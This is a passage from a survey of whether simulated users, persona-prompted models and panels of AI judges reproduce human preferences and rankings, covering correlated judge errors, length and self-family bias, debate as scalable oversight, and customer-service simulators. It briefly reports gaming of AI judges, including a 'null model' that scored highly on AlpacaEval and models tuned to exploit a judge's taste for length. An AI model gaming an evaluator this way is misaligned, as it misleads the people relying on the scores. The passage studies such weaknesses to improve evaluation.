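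In a simplified version of the food task, UserAlign came first both with perfectly consistent simulated users and with noisy ones, whose choices were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) compared eight methods of predicting which response a particular user will prefer, using two sets of simulated users and two sets of real ones. The simulated users' preferences came from formulas rather than prompted personas. In HelpSteer2, each user gives different weights to human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user is a random mixture of existing reward models. The real users were people comparing summaries of Reddit posts and people using Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

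The Spearman correlations below compare each simulation's ranking of the methods with the ranking from real users. They are calculated from the published accuracies for users seen in training. The Reddit column uses 100 labels per user.

| Simulated users | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.67 | 0.69 |

PerSPL, the team's own method, came first with all four groups, and the same two methods, LoRe and MRM, came second and third. HelpSteer2's high correlations are encouraging, but two of the eight methods ran on much smaller language models and were easy to rank last. The simulated and real groups also had different tasks, so the type of user was not the only difference between them.

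PersonalLLM may show how a simulator can favour a method built on the same assumptions. LoRe represents each user as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, which is also how PersonalLLM constructs its users. LoRe beat MRM by 3 points on PersonalLLM but trailed it by nearly 5 with the Reddit annotators. An existing reward model, used without further training, also ranked last of the eight on PersonalLLM but in the middle with real users.

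### Do personas disagree as people do?

A ranking transfers only if simulated annotators disagree about the same things as people, in about the same proportions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this for survey answers. They built a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, using 31 facts such as country, age, income and personal values. Two language models then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona.

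The researchers used the same 31 facts to predict both the people's and the models' answers. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part those facts explain and the rest, scaled so that the total human variance is 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

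Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's overall, but a model given similar personas mostly gives similar answers, whereas people with similar backgrounds often disagree. A researcher who checked only the total amount of disagreement would miss this difference. The models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were supposed to represent.

When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona left unexplained. Randomly flipping answers could add the rest, but it would not reproduce the reasons similar people disagree.

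An invented example shows how exaggerated group differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group in which 62% prefer method A to method B, and only 27% of the others prefer A. Overall, 48% prefer A, so B wins. If a simulator makes preferences depend almost entirely on group membership, the shares might become 86% and 1%. A then wins with 52%, even though the group sizes and each group's preferred method are still correct.

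Survey attitudes differ from preferences between two responses, but other studies also find that personas are weak guides to individual judgement. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", simulated copies of particular people, which varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. Research reviewed in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that the difficulty of a text and the annotator's own sensitivity explained more variation in labels than demographics did. Similarly, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to imitate individual annotators, for which demographic information alone was not enough. Earlier work discussed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that persona prompting works best when people agree, whereas a varied annotator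 pool is meant to add disagreement.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of persona-prompted models with human ratings on five tasks. On politeness and doctors' communication, none of the four models was as accurate as always guessing the average rating. The best model beat that guess on offensiveness, toxicity and safety. The benefit of adding synthetic ratings to human training data depended on the task. On offensiveness and safety, randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to represent particular clusters of people.

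Synthetic users can also disagree too much if their designers build in opposing tastes. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of preference pairs on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. The share was 27% for five real annotators of Reddit summaries. It was 98% for the six simulated users in the P-SOUPS dataset, whose personas have opposite preferences by design, and 16% for eight simulated users in PersonalLLM. The number of users affects this measure, but not enough to explain the gap between 98% and 27%.

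Dong and colleagues found that the gap between personalization methods could reach 36% when users strongly disagreed. A simulator like P-SOUPS could therefore make personalization look more valuable than it would be for people who mostly agree. The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are also perfectly consistent by construction, unlike real people. FSPO's refined personas are nearly as consistent, so a method that depends on consistent feedback may look better with them than with real users.

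### Imitating a particular person

A researcher could give the model examples of a real person's judgements instead of inventing personas. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgements of chatbot responses. Annotators could prefer either response or stay neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The team tried 64 combinations of language model, number of examples and extra information about how the annotator reached each judgement. The table shows how often the model matched the annotator's own label on new pairs.

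| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model without personal examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Model with personal examples, average of all combinations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended combination | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended combination gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the person's judgements and the person's reasons for them. It improved on the same model without examples by 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team picked the combination after seeing how all 64 combinations performed. Adding logs of how annotators clicked through the task usually made the predictions worse.

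Some of the improvement came from learning about the individual. Examples from the person being predicted gave results 3 to 4 points better, on average, than examples from someone else. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model still predicted that annotator's label about 36% of the time, whereas predicting the majority label would always be wrong in these cases. But on average the method was not reliably better than always guessing the person's most common label.

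Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to simulate on both tasks, and those who often stayed neutral were harder to simulate on helpfulness. A pool built from simulated copies of real people would therefore reproduce the majority's views more accurately than the minority's. It could give the right winner when most people agree but the wrong one in close comparisons, where a few misjudged dissenters can decide the order.

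## Can a varied panel of AI judges cancel the biases the judges share?

Researchers often use a panel of AI judges, in which several language models vote on each pair of responses, to try to compensate for the faults of each judge. Voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share, just as averaging over random scenes in a robot simulation can't remove an error present in every scene. Even models from rival developers share many of their mistakes.

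### What averaging removes

Suppose method A truly leads method B by $\Delta$ points. Judge $j$'s estimate of the lead, $\hat\Delta_j$, contains an error $c$ that all the judges share and an error $\varepsilon_j$ of its own. The average over $n$ judges is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\Delta_j = \Delta + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon_j$$

If the judges' individual errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but $c$ stays the same. If A is truly two points better and every judge gives B five extra points for length, B leads by three points no matter how many judges there are.

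A larger panel makes this mistake more likely. If each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 10 points, a single judge correctly ranks A first 38% of the time, by luck. A panel of 25 does so 7% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 0.1%.

Biases that point in different directions can cancel. If half of the judges gave B five extra points for length and the other half gave A five extra points for brevity, A would still have its correct lead of two points. When the aim is to predict a human ranking, a judge's preference does little harm if people share it to the same degree, as with length in AlpacaFarm.

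### Counting independent judges

Most panels fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

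$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.39$ are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above $1/\rho \approx 2.6$.

Researchers who count each judge's vote as a separate observation can mistake noise for a real difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare good and bad responses, and repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

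The effective number measures a panel's precision, but it doesn't show whether the judges' shared errors favour one method. If all the judges fail on the same hard questions and this affects A and B equally, the ranking is less certain but not biased. A constant bias towards B on every question would not raise the correlation, because correlation reflects only errors that vary from question to question. A panel with a high effective number can therefore still rank methods wrongly.

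### How much language models' errors overlap

The example of nine judges comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges came from seven model families and answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question.

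Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. On this and two similar tasks, ten human labels per question gave as much information as four to six independent ones, so people's errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did.

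Varying the prompt or the temperature, as many feedback simulators do, also helped little. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or raised the temperature to 0.5, the effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Each change applied to all nine judges, so this doesn't test a panel that mixes prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, mixed prompts across 21 judge configurations, which were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model family added more than a new prompt.

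*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same overlap in a much larger comparison, using multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. When both were wrong, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

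This affected rankings when one model graded another's answers. A judge that relies on its own answers accepts any mistake it would have made and rejects correct answers it would have missed. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. This is a particular problem for a laboratory comparing versions of its strongest model.

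Recent models still share many errors. Hossain and colleagues compared panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of how well judges recognize the better response in each pair.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
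| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from rival companies were the most accurate panel and made the most similar errors. Some of that similarity may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since judges that are all correct will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Adding weaker models raised the effective number but slightly lowered the accuracy of the vote. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strong judges.

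Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

### What a panel gains over one judge

A panel can still be worth using. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own models. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its judges, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

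Kohli found no such advantage over the best judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the panel of nine.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 |

However, a researcher can identify the best judge only by checking all of them against correct answers. Without those answers, a researcher who relies on one judge may pick a poor one. A panel protects against that risk even if it can't beat the best judge.

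*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested a panel against human preferences, which are the more relevant target here. People compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, and could prefer either answer or call a tie. On two sets of results, the majority vote of eight judges matched the human label 47.9% and 50.4% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (48.1% and 50.3%). A small model trained on a modest amount of human preference data did better than the panel, at 50.5% and 55.8%.

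A panel of AI judges also reproduces the spread of human opinion poorly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of judges choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. On three language tasks, 32 judges estimated the human shares about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues projected that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than four people.

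Choosing members for their differences helps somewhat. For panels of five or seven, the same team started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This increased a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges made similar errors, so a weaker judge with different ones improved the panel more.

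*RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) showed that a plain average of the judges' scores works best when judges make ordinary random errors, but that a judge with a large bias can pull the average far off. Averages that limit the influence of outliers are safer in that case, but they offer no protection when most judges share the bias, because the unbiased judge is then the outlier. If four judges give a response five extra points for length and a fifth gives none, the mean bias is four points and the median bias is five.

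With reference labels, researchers can learn how much weight to give each judge. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges that each rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, to predict the scores given by 14 simulated personas. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in those scores, the average of all ten explained 50%, and a learned combination explained 58%. Systematic shifts in the judges' scores cut the plain average's performance by up to 40%, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. But the personas were played by another language model, so any bias they shared with the judges would have counted as accuracy.

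### Length on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval shows how a shared bias can distort a public ranking. It grew out of AlpacaFarm, and in version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. The developers did not correct for length at first because people had shown a similar preference for long answers. Once model builders began optimizing for the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference for length further than they could have exploited people's.

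In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that a prompt alone could shift a GPT-4 model's win rate against its own normal answers. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three things: the two models, the lengths of their answers and the instruction. If model $m$ and the reference model $b$ write answers of length $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ to instruction $x$, the predicted chance that $m$ wins is

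$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, $\phi_m$ is the effect of length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term allows for models that do better or worse on difficult instructions. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so very long answers gain little over long ones. After fitting the formula, the team set the length term to zero and averaged over all instructions to estimate the win-rate if both models' answers were equally long. With this correction, the GPT-4 model's win-rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

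The correction changed the leaderboard considerably, as these examples from March 2024 show.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win-rate | Length-controlled win-rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral with DPO and best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
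| Mistral with KTO, another preference method | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

The Mistral model trained with DPO went from 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to 10 points behind. Open models trained on preferences fell the most, so raw win-rates would have overstated the benefit of those training methods.

Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement slightly short of statistical significance. Agreement was lower among the best models, which are harder to separate. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported correlations for 20 top models of 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.94 for its own automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard.

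Correcting AlpacaEval 2.0 for length left other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The null model was still the highest entry when the leaderboard received its last official update in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu. AlpacaEval 2.0 includes no leading models from 2025 or 2026, so it is of little use for comparing current systems.

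### Style in model judgements and human votes

A panel would probably not have fixed these problems. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rate answers on separate criteria as well as overall. For every judge, the style rating predicted the overall score almost perfectly. Style may not be driving the overall score, since a judge that scores an answer highly for other reasons may also rate its style highly. But if it is, averaging these four judges would leave its influence intact.

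People respond to style too. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula that ranks models from human votes (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect.

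Adjusting a ranking for length changes what it measures. A simulator meant to predict people's votes should favor longer answers as much as they do, while one meant to measure substance should not. AlpacaEval's length correction improved agreement with the raw votes, which suggests GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than people did. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so adjusting for length can remove some real quality.

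Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still active, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists models added in late October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone.

### Judges that favour their own family

A varied panel works better against a bias that differs between judges, such as favouring answers from the judge's own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers written by models from the same families. No judge assessed its own answers, because the answers from its family came from a model of a different size. The table shows the average percentage of support that each family's answers received.

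| Family that wrote the answers | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 |

Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers separates favouritism from quality. If each model family had reported the score from its own judge, Gemma would have matched Llama, but the other judges scored Gemma five points below Llama. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%.

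Judges favoured models from their own family by an average of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten. This advantage largely cancels in a panel with one judge from each of the four families. Each family gets a bonus from one judge in four, which raises its average by about 1 to 2 points, so the remaining distortion among the four is around one point. A model from a fifth family would get no bonus. Changing the composition of an evenly balanced panel altered 18.5% of individual comparisons.

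A ranking can stay the same despite this bias when the gaps between models are larger. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges of the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win-rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% and 28.2% from the other two, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order. Family bias could still affect comparisons of methods that all start from one model if one method trains on text from the judge's family.

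Researchers can more directly cancel the judges' preference for whichever response comes first by showing them every pair in both orders, but this loses information. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and each reversal counted as a tie.

### Debate and consultancy with human and model judges

Better information can also help a weak judge. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the model.

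Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy with human and model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for people. It also did better than consultancy with both kinds of judge, so the two formats ranked in the same order, but agreement on only two formats is weak evidence.

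Debate did better than consultancy in separate experiments with human judges and with model judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only model judges, and debate did better than consultancy on every type of task when the consultant's side was assigned at random.

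The size of the gap may depend on the debaters' skill. Michael and colleagues found evidence that more skilled debaters improve judges' accuracy in debate but reduce it in consultancy. These experiments also had known correct answers, so a format's score fell when a long or polished argument swayed a judge toward the wrong answer. On a preference leaderboard, the same weakness in judges can raise a model's rank.

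## Do simulated users rate and rank assistants as people do?

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation and sometimes rates the assistant afterwards. It can go wrong in either role. A judge of a debate or a leaderboard entry reads finished text, but a user's messages change what the assistant does next, so a simulator has to imitate people's behaviour as well as their judgement.

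Simulated users usually cooperate more than people do and give higher ratings. They can still rank assistants roughly correctly when the assistants differ a lot, but they are unreliable when the assistants are close. Giving simulators information from real conversations has improved them more consistently than instructing them to act more like people.

### People in place of a simulated customer

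Tau-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. An agent handles airline and retail requests by looking up and changing records, while a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The team then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

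They summarized each simulator's likeness to people in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each measured habit, if the simulator's rate is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the similarity is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. 1% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people at each level of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings match people's.

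The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the team compared the groups of participants with one another. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-4o-mini's 72.1. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, in polite full sentences, and to suggest another approach when the agent made a mistake. People sent fragments, gave details when asked and sometimes complained.

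Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had held, its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale's range, and its scores for whether the agent seemed human were higher by 55% of the range. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix the behaviour with a persona prompt based on these findings. In it, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The table compares the two prompts on 50 tasks. All values except the index are percentages.

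| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns changing strategy | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Similarity index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and less quick to reveal everything, but it also made it too uncertain and lowered the index by 6 points. About 4 of those points came from the score for reactions to errors, which is sensitive to rare habits. For example, a fall in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% cuts the similarity for that habit from 100 to 70. The average gap between simulated and human success rates also grew, from 18 to 29 points.

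The main experiment used the same agent throughout, so it measures how far simulators shift an agent's score but provides little evidence about how they rank agents. The ranking would stay the same if every agent's score shifted equally, but cooperative customers probably help some agents more than others. An agent that is bad at asking questions gains most from a customer who volunteers every detail, much as sliding along walls helped some robots in Habitat far more than others. The team repeated the test with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five simulators, but used it to check the ranking of the simulators.

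### Errors that differ between groups of people

A simulator can also match some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

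The team sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks from each level. The calibration error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across these levels. For US participants it was 15.1 points, although the overall success rates were fairly close, at 45% with people and 50% in simulation. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks in simulation, but it succeeded on them 31% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

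Part of this error probably comes from how the team sorted the tasks. If the agent has a one-in-five chance of succeeding at a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then look impossible. A new set of simulated runs would also have differed from the original levels. The sorting cannot explain the differences between groups, because every group drew on the same tasks.

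The table gives each group's results and the change in calibration error after two alterations to the simulator's prompt. One told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly. The other gave the customer a name and a city from the participants' country. A negative change is an improvement.

| Group | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error | Change with less politeness | Change with name and city |
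|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 | +2.4 | not tested |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 | -4.9 | not tested |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 | -6.2 | -7.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 | -4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The gap between the two US groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52% versus 33%. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

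Telling the simulator to be less polite brought it closer to three groups and further from two, and naming a country helped for India but hurt for Kenya. Some of these changes may be noise, because there were only 18 tasks and 11 of them moved to a different level of difficulty after the politeness instruction alone. Still, adding a demographic label was no more reliable here than for simulated survey answers.

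Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones, where the user more often caused the problem. This could affect rankings, because an agent that is good at recovering from a customer's mistakes has fewer chances to show it in simulation.

### Comparing several assistants

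In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether simulators reproduce people's ranking of assistants. They collected 909 conversations from 107 people. In each, a person worked with one of nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored them.

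Some simulated users received only the task and basic background. Others also received a profile of a real participant that GPT-4o had extracted from their conversation. A profile could cover what the person knew, what they wanted in the document, and how they wrote and responded. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings across 27 groups, each made up of one assistant at one difficulty level or on one document type. In the last column, GPT-4o scored the real conversations and simulated none, so that column tests it only as a rater.

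| Task | Simulated user without profile | Simulated user with best profile | Real user, GPT-4o as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Profiles brought the simulated results closer to people's on both tasks. In tutoring, most of the remaining error came from the rater, while in document creation more came from the simulated conversation. A description of how the person interacted worked best for tutoring, and a full profile worked best for document creation. Writing style alone had little effect, so imitating people's typos and sentence fragments does little to improve a ranking.

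The correlations for documents are weaker evidence than they seem, because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings and marked down only the two small Phi-3 models. If those two took the bottom six of the 27 places in both rankings, a simulator that ordered everything else at random would still average a correlation of about 0.52, close to the result without profiles. The correlation of 0.70 with profiles is clearly better, but much of it also comes from the two Phi-3 models, which were easy to rank.

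The profiles may also have carried information about the assistant. Someone with a poor tutor may have written curt, critical messages, which the profile would record as the person's style. The simulated user would then be critical of the same tutor, which would raise the correlation without better simulation. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately created this fault by turning dissatisfaction with one agent into a lasting trait of the simulated user. Agreement with the reference ranking fell slightly when the simulated users then met other agents. Dou and colleagues later used their profiles to compare 18 assistants, more than half of which had no human ratings to check against.

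A fixed profile also leaves out how users change during a conversation. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who learns. The simulator keeps a map of the concepts behind a question and how they depend on each other. After each reply, it raises the user's understanding of a concept by one level if the assistant explained the concept well, the user already understood the concepts it depends on, and the reply did not contain too much.

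To test it, they collected 705 sessions in which people learned about competition mathematics or specialist questions. Some sessions compared three teaching strategies, and others compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. For pairs that people clearly told apart, the simulator preferred the same side as people 73% of the time for mathematics and 74% for specialist questions, where guessing would give 50%. Across both subjects combined, the rate was 78% for teaching strategies and 69% for models.

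These rates cover only pairs whose human results differed noticeably, so simulated users would probably do worse on closer pairs. The rates are also less certain than they would be with the same number of independent comparisons, because the team scored the same sessions on up to four measures and counted each measure separately.

Modelling what users know helped less clearly on the rated quality of the conversation, the only measure that every simulator could produce. The learning user agreed with people on 17 of 22 comparisons, a simulated user with a fixed profile on 16, and the two without profiles on 15 and 14.

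Agreement was highest for beginners, at 13 of 13 comparisons in mathematics and 10 of 12 on specialist questions. For intermediate users in mathematics, it was no better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that more knowledgeable users care about things other than learning, which the simulator does not track. In a purely simulated comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V4 taught beginners the most and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users. The best assistant may well depend on the user, but this result is weaker evidence for that because the simulator was less accurate for advanced users than for beginners.

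Rankings look more stable when they include many assistants. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer in the retail tasks moved one agent's success rate by up to 9 points. *GAUGE* (2026) made a similar change for 25 agents, and their order hardly moved. The correlation between an AI judge's ranking and the ranking from an automatic check of the outcome was 0.94 when one model played the user and 0.93 when a model from another company did.

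Most of that agreement came from pairs of agents that were far apart in performance. The judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of nearly equal pairs, compared with under 1% of widely separated pairs. Developers deciding which version to release usually face close comparisons. *GAUGE* also measured agreement against a check of outcomes rather than human opinion, and the two can differ a lot. In the tau-bench study, participants considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check.

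*AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems by the satisfaction of simulated users with personas, then compared this ranking with one by NIST, the US standards agency. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.66, so the rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs. Tau was 0.91 on two newer collections. Some individual errors were still large. In a longer list of 14 systems, the simulated users placed one system tenth that NIST had placed third.

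### Training simulators on real conversations

Researchers can also fine-tune a simulator on messages from real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small assistant in conversations with different simulators. The simplest was a model told to play a user. The most realistic was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

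They then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side. The table shows the people's choices alongside scores from simulated conversations, in which two AI judges rated the assistant out of 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Win-rate against starting model, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
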